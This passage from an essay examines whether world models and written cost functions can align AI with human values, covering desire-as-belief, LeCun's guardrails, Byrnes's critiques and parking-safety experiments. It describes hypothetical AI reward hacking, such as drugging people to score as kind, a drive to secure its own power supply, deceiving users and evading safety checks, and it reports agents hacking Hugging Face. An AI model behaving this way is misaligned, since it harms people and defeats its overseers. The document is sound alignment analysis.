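Before the conversation, $C(A^\circ)$ and $C(A^\circ \mid A)$ are both 1/2, as required. Afterwards, $C(A^\circ)$ is 2/3, while $C(A^\circ \mid A)$ is still 1/2. You should therefore want Meane to get the job to degree 2/3 by one calculation and 1/2 by the other. Lewis concluded that desire as belief must be rejected, because giving up Bayesian updating would be worse. Hájek and Pettit (2004), in *Desire Beyond Belief*, add that making the equation approximate doesn't help, since the two sides can differ greatly in either direction.

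### How much the theorem rules out

The theorem is directed at one equation, and several philosophers have found nearby positions that survive. Price (1989), in *Defending desire-as-belief*, replaced it with

$$V(A) = C(A^\circ \mid A)$$

so that desire depends on how likely $A$ is to be good if it happens. In the example, this gives 1/2 both before and after the conversation, and the contradiction disappears. Lewis's answer, as Campbell (2017), in *Against Lewis on 'Desire as Belief'*, reconstructs it, was that Price's equation amounts to $V(A) = C(G \mid A)$, where $G$ is the proposition that something objectively good happens. On that view all rational agents ultimately desire the same thing. Lewis didn't believe this, but he made no attempt to refute it. His theorem therefore leaves the most ambitious kind of moral realism untouched, and that is the kind that would help most with value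 alignment.

Hájek and Pettit try to avoid Lewis's conclusion by reconsidering what "good" means. Lewis's proof holds $A^\circ$ fixed while the agent's beliefs change. If "hiring Meane is good" means roughly "I approve of hiring Meane", then its meaning depends on the agent's state of mind and can shift in just the way needed to keep the equation true. Lewis had anticipated this reply and thought it too easy. It also doesn't help with the present question, because a system for which "good" means "what I approve of" could satisfy the equation perfectly while caring only about digits of pi. Hájek and Pettit discuss other versions, in which goodness is the same for everyone and only the probabilities are the agent's own, but these need an account of that shared goodness.

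In a third reply, *Desire-as-belief revisited*, Bradley and List (2009) separate ordinary facts from facts about value. In their construction, the probability of a possible world is the probability of its ordinary facts multiplied by the probability of its evaluative facts. Learning an ordinary fact, such as that Meane gets the job, then leaves every purely evaluative belief unchanged. The colleague's tip caused trouble because it mixed the two kinds of fact. Bradley and List accept that facts and values are sometimes correlated in an agent's beliefs, but they argue that Invariance is implausible in such cases. For example, someone who is bad at sprinting and good at the high jump may hope that high-jumping counts for more in athletic greatness, and may change their mind on learning that they will sprint well after all.

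Bradley and List's construction makes desire as belief consistent, but it creates a problem for anyone who hopes to get values from a world model. If learning ordinary facts never changes beliefs about what is good, a system could learn every fact about grippers, hands and pain without becoming any more confident that crushing a hand is bad. They don't claim that facts and values can always be separated like this. Where the two can't be separated, someone who accepts desire as belief needs some principle that connects them.

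Philosophers also disagree about Invariance. Bradley and Stefánsson (2015), in *Desire, Expectation and Invariance*, argue that it conflicts with the decision theory Lewis used, in which $V$ can measure how welcome a piece of news would be. Something already known is no longer news, so its value returns to neutral. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz derives Invariance from the same theory, on the grounds that $V(A)$ is an average over the ways in which $A$ could be true, and learning $A$ doesn't change the weights in that average. Much of this dispute seems to be about whether the zero point of the scale should move when the agent learns something. Changing the decision theory may not avoid the problem, since Williams (2010), in *Counterfactual desire as belief*, argues that versions of Lewis's proof also work in causal decision theory, which evaluates acts by what they would bring about.

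The most useful remaining claim may be a weaker one from Broome's *Desire, belief and expectation* (1991), that a rational person desires things in proportion to their expected goodness. Broome thinks Hume's followers and opponents should both accept it. A planner that maximises expected reward already has this structure, with reward in place of goodness, but the structure doesn't ensure that the reward measures what is good.

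Bradley and Stefánsson also point out that desire as belief is a claim about what rationality requires, and that Humeans can accept such requirements. Lewis's theorem therefore does not prove that knowledge of values can never guide a system. Developers could build a system that estimates how good each outcome is and acts on the estimate, but they would have to build the connection between estimate and action and decide what the estimate measures.

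### If moral knowledge motivates by itself

Moral realists believe that some moral claims are true whatever anybody thinks of them. A realist can accept that facts about grippers don't motivate people and still hold that moral facts are different. If somebody sincerely agrees that it would be wrong to let the child get hurt but has no inclination to prevent it, we may suspect that they haven't fully understood what "wrong" means. Hájek and Pettit similarly observe that a person who judges an option right and doesn't take it owes an explanation. On the strongest version of this view, a superhuman reasoner would discover moral truths much as it discovers mathematical ones, and fully understanding them would mean caring about them.

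For moral realism to provide value alignment, a realist would first have to show that a system could discover moral truths by learning to predict. It is not obvious how it would, because a mistaken moral belief need not cause any wrong predictions about objects or people. A mistaken belief about what people *consider* wrong would cause some, but correcting it only improves the system's model of human values. The realist would also have to show that moral truths motivate every capable system, not only those that already care about doing right. The philosopher J. David Velleman doubts that all agents must pursue what they regard as good, and thinks that philosophers who assume so have described one particular, rather bland kind of agent.

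Even a system that acted on the moral truth might not be aligned with human values. If the moral truth required large sacrifices that most people would reject, the system would be good, but it wouldn't be pursuing what those people value.

Steve Petersen's *Superintelligence as Superethical* (2017) relies on less metaphysics. Petersen starts from the premise that human-friendly goals are too complex for programmers to write down, so a superintelligence would have to learn its final goals. It would then have to reason about what its goals should be, which he thinks involves making them coherent. Since there is no sharp line between one agent's goals and another's, a superintelligence seeking coherence might take everyone's goals into account, which would be a kind of ethical reasoning.

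Petersen argues only that this could happen. To show that it must, he would have to show that a system's goals can't be coherent unless they include other people's. But the goal of calculating digits of pi seems coherent, and a system could know a great deal about what people want without treating those wants as reasons to act. He also assumes that the system is still learning its final goals, so something has to determine what counts as getting them right.

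In *Existential Risk from AI and Orthogonality* (2022), Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon criticise the usual argument for AI risk. One premise is that AI may become superintelligent and escape human control, and the other is the orthogonality thesis. They claim that the first premise needs general intelligence of the kind people have, which includes the ability to question whether one's goals are worth pursuing. They claim that the second is plausible only for instrumental intelligence, which is skill at reaching given goals. If "intelligence" means different things in the two premises, the conclusion doesn't follow.

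This demand for clarity is fair, but the argument for risk can be restated using instrumental intelligence throughout. To rebut that version, Müller and Cannon would need to show that a system can't outmanoeuvre people through great skill at planning, persuasion and computer security unless it also has the kind of intelligence that evaluates goals, and that such evaluation favours good goals. A system needs some standard to judge whether its goal is worth pursuing, and if that standard is its current goal, it will probably conclude that it should keep pursuing it. Müller and Cannon also accept that badly designed instrumental AI could do very serious damage.

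### The genie that knows but does not care

In AI safety, the same debate often starts from a story about wishes. In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), imagines a device that brings about any outcome you specify. Your mother is trapped in a burning building, so you tell the device to increase her distance from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body high into the air. You could forbid explosions, but then she might fall out of a window and break her neck. Yudkowsky concludes that there is "no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality".

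The device in the story isn't intelligent, but one might expect a clever AI to know what you meant. Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, responded in a 2013 essay, *The genie knows, but doesn't care*, that a superintelligence would understand the wish, perhaps better than the person making it, but would still act on the goals its programmers gave it before either they or the system understood human values properly. *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (Barnett, 2023) emphasises that Bensinger's genie is obedient. It carries out the exact goal it was given, but doesn't care what its programmers intended.

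Similarly, people can understand the process that shaped them without adopting its aim. A MIRI research agenda, which Barnett quotes, notes that people who learn that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction do not suddenly find contraception abhorrent.

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell objected to this kind of story in a public debate on AI risk in 2023. Her example was a scenario in which people ask an AI to fix climate change, and it decides to eliminate humans because they emit carbon. Mitchell called this the fallacy of dumb superintelligence, because a machine "smarter than humans in all respects" could hardly fail to understand why people made the request. She is right about that, and any version of the story that relies on a misunderstanding should be dropped, but Bensinger's version doesn't rely on one.

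Herd (2023), in *The (partial) fallacy of dumb superintelligence*, agrees that understanding is not enough but finds something useful in Mitchell's intuition. Early writers on AI risk feared that a system might improve so suddenly that its developers would have to set its goals before it had learned anything, and its understanding would come too late to help. Neural networks have turned out to learn fairly gradually, so developers can stop training partway, when a system understands a good deal about people but isn't yet dangerous, and use what it knows to specify its goals.

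Herd gives several examples. One is to state an agent's goals in ordinary language and rely on the underlying language model to interpret them. Another, from the researcher Steven Byrnes, is to get a system to think about a concept such as human flourishing, find which parts of the network are active, and connect those parts to the component that assigns value. Even RLHF fits the pattern, because a limited number of human judgements can have broad effects in a model that already understands what they are about. Only RLHF uses human feedback, but in all of these proposals a person chooses the concept or the instruction. Herd also warns that they would produce only a loose initial alignment, which might not last as the system keeps learning.

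### Barnett's argument from GPT-4

Barnett asks whether MIRI's researchers should have become more optimistic after OpenAI released GPT-4, a language model that follows instructions and answers ethical questions fairly sensibly. The essay's argument depends on distinguishing three things. A system may *understand* human values without revealing what it knows, since it could lie or stay silent. People may have an explicit *specification* of those values, by which Barnett means a function they can consult to find out how good or bad an outcome is. Finally, a system may *care* about those values, so that it tries to bring about good outcomes.

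Barnett's argument is about how hard it is to specify human values for an AI. MIRI's researchers had written that this would be difficult, as would getting the AI to care about those values. Nate Soares, for instance, wrote in 2016 that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". GPT-4 could already distinguish good outcomes from bad ones in text nearly as well as an ordinary person, and Barnett expected its successors to do better. If people can ask a model how good an outcome is, then specifying values has turned out to be easier than MIRI expected. Barnett does not claim that GPT-4 cares about human values, or that MIRI ever expected AI to be unable to understand people.

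This is a reasonable point, but it doesn't show that prediction alone yields a usable specification. OpenAI trained GPT-4 with human feedback as well as text prediction, so the model's tendency to give sensible moral answers may come partly from that feedback.

Yudkowsky replied that since 1996 he had never thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict what people approve of. The problem he had always meant was getting something into an AI's preferences, which is different from getting it into the AI's predictive model. He compared better prediction to smoother ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine, which might be part of the mechanism but were never the main difficulty. In his view, the complexity of human values matters because a complicated target is harder to get into a system's preferences than a simple one.

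Barnett also quotes earlier remarks by Soares and Bensinger. Soares recalls people arguing that an AI could of course learn about value by reading Wikipedia and watching humans, and that "the hard bit is in making it care". Bensinger concedes that he and Yudkowsky did not expect AI to handle language so well so early, and says this changed some of their models of AI. Barnett thought Yudkowsky was mostly answering a claim the essay had not made.

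A commenter on Barnett's essay tried to locate the remaining disagreement. In their summary, the complexity of human values might seem to make it nearly impossible for a system to end up with them by luck, but with a model like GPT-4 available, a short piece of code could tell a system to call the model and ask what is good. Barnett accepted this as a fair summary of his side. Another commenter objected that a program could just as easily dial a random phone number and ask whoever answers, and nobody thinks this solves much of the alignment problem. The analogy is weak because a stranger on the phone would be slow and would know little about the decision, whereas a language model could be part of the system and share its information. But it does show that a system able to ask what is good still needs a reason to act on the answer.

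### Where the two sides still differ

Barnett, Herd and Yudkowsky all accept that very capable systems will understand human values well, and that a system could understand those values without caring about them. Somebody or something therefore has to connect the understanding to the system's choices, so none of the three defends the no-input reading. They disagree about how hard that connection is to make and how much the understanding helps.

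One argument for pessimism is that training treats beliefs and goals differently. False beliefs lead to wrong predictions, so training corrects them, but a system with bad goals may predict just as well as one with good goals. Optimists reply that developers choose what training penalises and can penalise bad behaviour as directly as false predictions. This is true, but someone must then decide which behaviour is bad, through feedback or by writing rules. Penalties also correct only behaviour that appears in training, and a system with bad goals might behave well there because doing so serves those goals.

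Another commenter on Barnett's essay argues that a better world model makes every goal easier to point to, including human values. Better understanding therefore doesn't obviously make good goals easier for training to find relative to bad ones, which is what matters.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is more hopeful in an essay responding to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Language models learn early in training what people mean by helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty. Carlsmith accepts that a model could know these concepts without being motivated by them, but he thinks that learning them early makes them more likely to shape its motives. Natural selection, by contrast, could not have made our ancestors want to maximise their genetic fitness as such, because until recently nobody had the concept. This is a plausible reason to expect human-like goals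 more often than if goals were picked at random, though Carlsmith still thinks the motives of current systems may be quite alien.

Carlsmith also disagrees with Yudkowsky and Soares about how closely a system's values must match human values. He grants that if a system optimised the long-term future extremely hard, even slightly wrong values could lead to a world that people would find nearly worthless. He therefore thinks developers should aim for systems that follow instructions and refuse to seize power, which could be safe with less accurate values. He compares them to image classifiers, many of which are reliable enough to use even though they make some mistakes that no person would make. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that such systems would be a better near-term aim, but expect attempts to build them to fail.

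It is also unclear what would count as evidence that a system cares. One participant in the discussion of Barnett's essay asked how anyone could know that GPT-4 merely predicts human preferences and doesn't have them, since this is a strong claim about the inside of a network that people barely understand. The opposite claim is just as strong, and a sensible answer to a moral question is compatible with either. A more informative test would be to give the system a task, without mentioning ethics, that it could finish faster by hurting somebody, and see whether its own prediction of the injury makes it choose a different plan.

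## Can built-in costs and guardrails replace human feedback?

If understanding human values does not make a system act on them, designers can try to make it do so with objectives written in advance. On the written-goal reading, those objectives and a world model are enough for value alignment. Yann LeCun, the best-known defender of this idea, argues that such systems would be safer than today's language models.

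### A task and some guardrails

In a Harvard lecture, LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, divided the cost into two parts. The task cost measures how far the final predicted state is from the goal. The guardrail costs measure danger, and they apply to every predicted state along the way. If the world model predicts the states $\hat{s}_1, \dots, \hat{s}_H$ for a sequence of actions, the planner looks for the sequence with the lowest total

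$$J = C_{\text{task}}(\hat{s}_H) + \sum_{t=1}^{H} \sum_i G_i(\hat{s}_t)$$

where each $G_i$ is one guardrail.

Suppose a robot has to put a cup on a shelf and a child's hand is in the way. The task cost is the cup's final distance from its place, in centimetres, and a guardrail adds 1,000 for each step in which the gripper presses on a person. The direct route has a task cost of 0 but presses on the hand once, so its total is 1,000. A detour that leaves the cup 2 centimetres off has a total of 2, and doing nothing has a total of 60. The planner therefore picks the detour. A guardrail that checked only the final state could miss the contact, because the child may have pulled the hand away by then.

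For longer tasks, LeCun proposes planning at several levels. For a trip from an office in New York to Paris, the top-level plan is to reach the airport, and a lower-level plan is to go down to the street and find a taxi. Each level has its own guardrails. When the future is uncertain, the world model can predict several outcomes, and the planner can prepare for the average or the worst of them.

LeCun first described the design in a 2022 position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. The agent in that paper also has an "intrinsic cost", which works somewhat like innate drives in animals and covers things like pain, hunger and curiosity. A separate component, the critic, learns to estimate future intrinsic cost. The critic can change with experience, but LeCun wants the intrinsic cost to be immutable so that neither learning nor outside tampering can turn the agent toward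 bad behaviour.

### "By design, not by fine-tuning"

LeCun often says that AI should be safe "by design, not by fine-tuning". In a February 2025 talk in Paris, transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he added that fine-tuning is the approach for language models. Fine-tuning makes bad outputs less likely, mostly in situations that resemble the training examples. A planner with guardrails checks each candidate plan before acting, so the check also applies in situations that never came up in training.

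LeCun also offered a mathematical reason for giving up on language models. If each new piece of text has a probability $e$ of making the answer wrong, an answer with $n$ pieces is correct with probability $(1-e)^n$. With an error rate of 0.1% and a thousand pieces, the probability is 37%. But the formula assumes that errors are independent and that a model never recovers from one, and models that check and revise their work do recover. The contrast between trained habits and explicit checks is a better argument, and it doesn't depend on the formula.

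Still, the design only ensures that the planner takes the guardrails into account. The guardrails may not cover everything people care about, and the world model may fail to predict the events they are supposed to catch. The planner can also violate a guardrail if every alternative has a higher cost. If leaving the cup off the shelf had a cost of 5,000 and there were no way around the hand, the planner would press on the hand at a cost of 1,000. Preventing this requires a hard constraint, which rules a plan out no matter how well it does on the task.

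LeCun's company, AMI Labs, still makes this promise. It says it aims to build systems that are "controllable and safe", with world models that let agents plan "subject to safety guardrails". The intended uses include industrial process control, robotics, wearable devices and healthcare. Guardrails will probably be much easier to write for process control than for healthcare, because an engineer can usually state the maximum safe pressure in a tank, but there is no comparable number for treating a patient well.

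Recent accidents with AI agents have not changed LeCun's mind. In an October interview with *Fortune*, summarised in *'I think he's completely deluded'* (Constantin, 2026), he discussed several incidents, including one in July when OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He called the incidents "totally preventable" and blamed "leaky and horribly designed" sandboxes, the isolated environments that should have contained the agents.

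Better containment might well have prevented the hack. But LeCun also said that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do", which is a problem for relying on written goals. If he is right, people gave the agents a goal that did not rule out breaking into another company's systems, and the omission became obvious only after the break-in. Those agents were language models, but a designer writing a cost function could leave out the same prohibition.

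### How would one write a cost for kindness?

Byrnes (2023) gives the most detailed criticism of LeCun's design in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. Byrnes accepts that the architecture might lead to kind and controllable AI, but only if somebody works out what code to put in the intrinsic cost. LeCun's paper has just a few phrases about this: the agent might feel good when it interacts with people, receives praise or perceives joy nearby, and bad when people are in pain.

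Some of the other drives in the paper would make matters worse. If hunger means a low battery, an agent that minimises hunger has a reason to make sure nobody can stop it from recharging, perhaps by charming its owners or securing its own power supply. Pain and curiosity have similar effects, because people might hurt the agent or fail to provide anything new to explore.

Designers could leave these drives out, but Byrnes thinks an agent may need curiosity to learn at all. He adds, much as Bostrom does, that useful goals such as designing a better solar cell have the same effect. People also feel hunger, pain and curiosity, and many of them are kind, but Byrnes attributes this to the innate drives toward kindness that most people also have. Sociopaths have the other drives without the drives toward kindness, and treating them kindly doesn't make them kind in return.

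How worrying this is depends on what the system can do. A robot arm that plans a few seconds ahead has no realistic way to take over its power supply, whatever its cost function. Byrnes is concerned with systems that can do human-level research, which LeCun hopes to build.

The cost for kindness is harder to build, and LeCun does not explain how to do it, so Byrnes suggests a version. Developers record video from the robot's cameras while it flails about, and pay people to rate the frames from 1 to 10 on whether the robot is interacting with people, it is in their company, people nearby are feeling joy, somebody is praising it, or somebody is in pain. The developers then train a neural network to predict the ratings, freeze it, and put it in the intrinsic cost, with pain counting against the total.

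Suppose the robot straps people into beds and keeps them on morphine and heroin, and in their delirium they repeatedly thank it for leaving the drip on. The table compares Byrnes's scores for this scene with invented scores for an ordinary family dinner, and weights each question equally.

| Question | Family dinner | Drugged people |
|---|---|---|
| Interacting with people | 8 | 10 |
| People feeling joy | 7 | 10 |
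| In people's company | 9 | 10 |
| Receiving praise | 2 | 10 |
| People in pain (subtracted) | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 25 | 40 |

The network could be working perfectly, since the drugged people really are close by, feeling good and full of praise. The five questions leave out what makes the scene horrible, such as the lack of consent. Developers could add questions about restraints and drugs, but as in Yudkowsky's story of the burning building, there would be other ways to get a high score that they had not thought of.

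Byrnes thinks some failure of this general kind is likely and sees no strong reason to expect otherwise, but he does not claim that the robot would necessarily fail in this way. Its plans depend on what the critic has learned to expect, and an agent that has never experienced the drugged scene may not be drawn to it, just as most people who know that heroin feels good don't seek it out.

The network can also score scenes wrongly. People rated ordinary footage, but the robot will later encounter scenes unlike any of it, and the network's scores for those could be almost anything. A planner makes this worse because it looks for whatever scores best, so it will tend to find scenes that the network scores too highly. Byrnes imagines an agent that gets good scores from watching films of happy people, starts making its own, and discovers that certain strange textures produce enormous scores. The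 critic has the same weakness, since the plan it rates highest among many may be one it has badly misjudged.

Byrnes's version of the cost also depends on people rating what the robot's cameras record. Nobody has shown how to write a cost for kindness without such ratings, though it may be possible.

### Three attempts at a repair

In the discussion of the essay, one reader pointed out that the cost module would probably receive the world model's latent variables instead of raw video, which might make it harder to fool with strange textures. Byrnes agreed that this could reduce the problem, but thought it would make the ratings harder to assign. If somebody feels physically well but is psychologically distressed, the right rating could depend on which of these the latent variables represent, and people can't easily tell. The latent variables also change as the world model learns, while the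 cost module is supposed to stay fixed, so it may eventually misread them.

Ivan Vendrov is more optimistic about inspection. In *Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence* (2022), he argues that a separate, purely predictive model makes an agent easier to understand. It can be hard to tell why an ordinary policy takes a given action. LeCun's agent chooses an action because it predicts the action will lead to a particular low-cost state. If people can decode the predicted states, they can check a plan for catastrophes before the agent carries it out.

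This is a real advantage, since a person who saw a plan to drug people would presumably object. But Vendrov's case depends partly on the separation surviving training. If developers train all the parts together, the world model may start to influence decisions in ways nobody intended. A capable agent might also learn to predict the safety checks and avoid them. Vendrov expects most of the safety to come from testing and careful deployment, at a cost that rises steeply with the reliability required. Byrnes, commenting on the essay, was more pessimistic and wrote that understanding such a system looks extraordinarily hard, but that other approaches would be even worse. People who inspect the system's plans are also still judging its behaviour, but before it acts.

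In another response, *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* (2023), Roman Leventov proposes changes to the architecture itself. One is an "altruism controller", which tracks how much of each plan's low cost comes from kindness and how much comes from things like power and resources. It is normal for resources to dominate when a robot decides how to open a kitchen cabinet. But if they dominate its plan for the whole day while people are around, the controller raises an alarm and the agent reconsiders the plan.

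The controller might help with hunger and curiosity, but not with the plan to drug people. That plan's low cost comes almost entirely from the kindness terms, so the controller would rate it as very altruistic. Leventov also suggests adding components to the critic that check whether plans meet human standards in ethics, science and other disciplines. He acknowledges that people disagree about those standards, and he is not sure a network could learn them by imitation. He also acknowledges that the controller might fail or that the robot might tamper with it. Byrnes replied that even if only one person's opinion mattered, he would have no idea what code to write.

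### Rewards from measurements

The reward can also come from measurements instead of a written definition of what is good. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), the reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton propose that agents learn from the measured consequences of their actions, such as exam results, heart rate or carbon dioxide levels. If a user asks for help getting fitter, the reward might combine heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken. Silver and Sutton think that agents which rely on people to judge their actions in advance can't easily discover ideas that those people fail to appreciate.

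Other researchers are interested in similar ideas. *RLxF*, a 2026 workshop at ICML, a major machine learning conference, was about "world feedback", meaning signals from physical, digital, economic or social systems that reflect the results of an agent's actions. The organisers' examples include health indicators and market responses.

Such measurements have one clear advantage over ratings, since a bad plan can't improve somebody's heart rate just by looking convincing. But a measurement isn't the same as what people care about. A fitness tracker counts steps when its wearer shakes a wrist, and an agent that bullied its user into walking all day would do well on steps while making the user miserable. Somebody also has to choose the measurements and decide how much each matters.

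Silver and Sutton propose letting users correct the reward. Users report how satisfied they are, and the system uses these reports to adjust how it combines measurements into the reward, so a small amount of human input can guide a large amount of learning from the environment. This seems sensible, but it reduces the need for human feedback without eliminating it.

Byrnes replied in April 2025 that this proposal, too, has an unsolved technical alignment problem. An agent that ultimately learns to increase reported satisfaction can do so by helping users, but also by deceiving or pressuring them. Developers would notice and correct clumsy manipulation but might miss skilful manipulation, and training against the cases they notice could teach the agent to avoid getting caught. A measurement therefore works best as a reward when the agent can change the reading only by changing the thing being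 measured.

### When a guardrail makes things worse

Guardrails against collisions meet that condition fairly well, and researchers can test them. Wang (2026), in *Learning from World Feedback*, compared several in a simulated 10-by-10-metre arena, where a robot had to reach a goal among eight fixed and four moving obstacles. The robot could sense distances in 32 directions but not the obstacles' speeds. The planner minimised the distance to the goal plus $\lambda R$, where $R$ is a measure of risk and $\lambda$ sets its weight. Wang kept the world model and the planner the same and changed only the risk measure.

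One measure was the world model's own uncertainty. This is a standard choice, since it seems sensible to avoid situations the model can't predict well. The other three used information from the world. The second was the distance from the planned path to the nearest obstacle the robot could currently sense, and the third was the time until the path came too close to an obstacle. The fourth came from a small network trained to predict collisions from about 50,000 recorded steps, each labelled with whether a collision followed. The table shows the percentage of 200 attempts that ended in a collision.

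| Weight $\lambda$ | Model uncertainty | Learned collision predictor | Time to collision | Distance to obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26 | 26 | 26 | 26 |
| 1 | 30 | 16 | 12 | 4 |
| 5 | 34 | 14 | 11 | 1 |

Penalising uncertainty did not prevent collisions and apparently caused some. The rise from 26% to 34% could partly be chance, since each figure has a margin of error of six or seven points, but the difference between 34% and 1% is too large to be chance. Wang found that the model was often most uncertain in open areas with little training data, while moving obstacles were fairly easy to predict once the robot had sensed them. The penalty therefore pushed the robot out of open space and toward the obstacles, and it did not discourage collisions that the model could predict confidently.

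Better prediction did not help much either. One world model had half the prediction error of another, but the planner did about equally well with both. Giving a model 16 times as much data cut its error by a factor of more than three but reduced collisions only from 16% to 14%. Wang notes that accuracy matters more when the robot can observe everything relevant and costs change gradually. The study took place in a simple simulation, but safety there depended much more on what the planner penalised than on how well the model predicted.

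Nobody rated the robot's driving in this study, so the guardrails replaced human feedback. This was possible because everybody involved already agreed that collisions were bad, and a simulator can record collisions without human judgment.

### Parking without accidents

Kim, Yuceel and colleagues (2026), in *JEPA-Shield*, went further and built a guardrail with a mathematical guarantee. Their task is parking a simulated car, or a tractor with a trailer, using overhead images. The vehicle must not hit anything or leave the permitted area, and the trailer must not jackknife (fold too far toward the tractor). The world model predicts in a latent space, where none of these failures is directly visible, so the system uses two additional networks. One converts the predicted latent states into movements in metres and degrees, and the other marks where in the current image the vehicle must not go.

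The predicted movements are never exactly right, so Kim and colleagues measured how wrong they tend to be. They took 1,000 recorded drives that they had not used for training and gave each a score

$$R_c = \max_{h,d} \frac{\text{error}_{h,d}}{\sigma_{h,d}}$$

where $h$ is the number of steps ahead, $d$ is a coordinate such as position or heading, and $\sigma_{h,d}$ is a typical scale for errors of that kind. The score is the worst error of the whole drive. They then sorted the scores and took the 951st smallest, $\hat{q}$, and drew a band of width $\hat{q}\,\sigma_{h,d}$ on either side of every new prediction. If the next drive is statistically like the recorded ones, its entire path stays within the band with a probability of at least 95%.

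Before the vehicle moves, the system checks whether it would be safe anywhere inside the band. It also checks whether the vehicle could still stop safely after each step of the proposed plan. At the first step that fails this check, the system drops the rest of the plan and keeps a safe stop in reserve. This is a hard constraint, so no amount of progress toward the parking space can outweigh it.

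None of the 288 trials had a safety violation. The car parked successfully in 84.4% of trials, the tractor-trailer in 82.3%, and a car in a photorealistic copy of a real car park in 99.0%. The remaining trials ended safely, but the vehicle did not reach its parking space. When Kim and colleagues removed the shield, 34.4% of the tractor-trailer trials became unsafe and success fell to 60.4%, so the shield improved safety without reducing parking success.

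A more ordinary guardrail used a network to predict the distance to the nearest obstacle, and the planner added a large penalty if the predicted distance was negative. This is close to the simplest way to implement LeCun's formula, but between 12.5% and 41.7% of trials were unsafe, depending on the setting. The network's predictions were sometimes too optimistic, and a finite penalty would not guarantee safety even if the predictions were accurate.

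The system had no violations in 288 trials, but even if those trials were a random sample of such tasks, the true violation rate could still be about 1%. The guarantee assumes that obstacles stand still and that the system marks unsafe areas correctly. It also applies to a plan that the vehicle carries out without replanning, whereas in the trials the system replanned every fifth of a second. Within these limits, the result is good evidence for the written-goal reading. The developers specified what counted as unsafe, and the system parked safely in places it had not encountered during training, without anybody judging how it drove.

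### Hazards that nobody wrote down

In *JEPA-Shield*, the difficult part was predicting violations of known rules. In *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of 163 works, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) separate this kind of prediction failure from a failure in the cost itself. In the first, the cost includes a hazard but the system underestimates it. In the second, the world model may predict everything correctly, but the hazard is missing from the cost.

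More data and wider safety margins help prevent a robot from crushing a hand only if the cause would be its model's failure to predict the contact. In their survey, Wang and Zhang also warn that a system's meeting its internal cost limit doesn't show that the limit covers every relevant harm.

Even when the cost function includes the right hazard, the designer has to decide how to combine harm across trips. A limit on average harm may permit a few terrible accidents if most trips go well, while a limit on the harm in each trip may rule out plans that most people would accept. The choice depends partly on how much risk is acceptable, which someone has to decide.

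Avoiding collisions is a favourable case for built-in costs and guardrails in almost every respect. A collision depends on the positions of objects, which sensors can measure, and people rarely disagree about whether one has occurred. Stopping the vehicle is also a safe default that Kim and colleagues' system can always fall back on.

Human welfare has none of these advantages. Whether morphine is good for somebody depends on whether they are in pain, whether they agreed to it and how it will affect the rest of their life, and a camera can't measure most of that. The best evidence is often what people say, which a capable system can influence. There may not be a safe default either. If an elderly person has fallen and cannot get up, a care robot that stops whenever it is unsure could leave them on the floor.

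Designers of most practical systems can list the worst and most obvious hazards, and guardrails against those seem well worth having. Other hazards are harder to cover. Suppose the car from the parking experiment stops in front of a hospital's ambulance entrance. It has hit nothing and stayed within the permitted area, so it has violated none of its guardrails. LeCun's guardrails are immutable only for the agent, and as Leventov points out, engineers can still revise them slowly between versions. They could add a rule about entrances. But unless somebody thought of it in advance, they will add it because an ambulance driver complained, and that complaint is a human judgement of what the system did.

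## Can a goal be computed from the model alone?

A designer who can't list every hazard might instead use a general formula whose terms are all predictions. For example, it could measure how surprising an outcome would be, or how many places a person could still reach. The world model would supply the numbers, so nobody would have to judge the system's behaviour or describe good outcomes. The two-room argument doesn't rule out such a formula, and researchers have proposed several.

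### Acting to avoid surprise

The most ambitious proposal is active inference, a theory that the neuroscientist Karl Friston developed to explain the brain. According to the theory, perception and action both reduce surprise, which is how improbable an observation is under the agent's model. An agent can revise its predictions to fit what it senses, or it can act to bring about the observations it predicted.

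To choose between plans, the agent calculates the expected free energy of each one and picks the lowest. In slightly simplified notation, the formula in *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs* (2024) is

$$G = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \Big( -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \tilde{P}(o_t)\big] \;-\; \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(Q(s_t \mid o_t)\,\|\,Q(s_t)\big)\big] \Big)$$

where $o_t$ is what the agent observes at time $t$, $s_t$ is the state of the world, and $Q$ stands for the agent's predictions if it follows the plan. The first term is low when the plan leads to observations that are probable under $\tilde{P}$, the preferred distribution. The second term subtracts the expected information gain, which is how much the observation would change the agent's beliefs about the state. (KL measures how far apart two probability distributions are.)

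In the corridor example, Left leads the robot to room A with probability 0.9, and Right leads it to room B with probability 0.9. Suppose $\tilde{P}$ gives A a probability of 0.9 and B a probability of 0.1, and the robot can see which room it has entered. With logarithms to base 2, the first term is 0.47 for Left and 3.00 for Right. The information gain is 0.47 for both, so $G$ is 0 for Left and about 2.54 for Right, and the robot goes left. If the two probabilities in $\tilde{P}$ were swapped, it would go right.

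One objection to the idea that agents only avoid surprise is that such an agent could succeed by finding a dark, silent room and staying there. *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) discusses this objection in a dialogue, where Friston replies that surprise depends on the agent's model. A dark room is unsurprising only to an agent that expects to live in one, as some cave animals do. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* (Schwartenbeck, FitzGerald and colleagues, 2013) adds that most agents would find it highly surprising to be shut in a dark room and starving, however predictable the darkness is.

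### Who sets the expectations?

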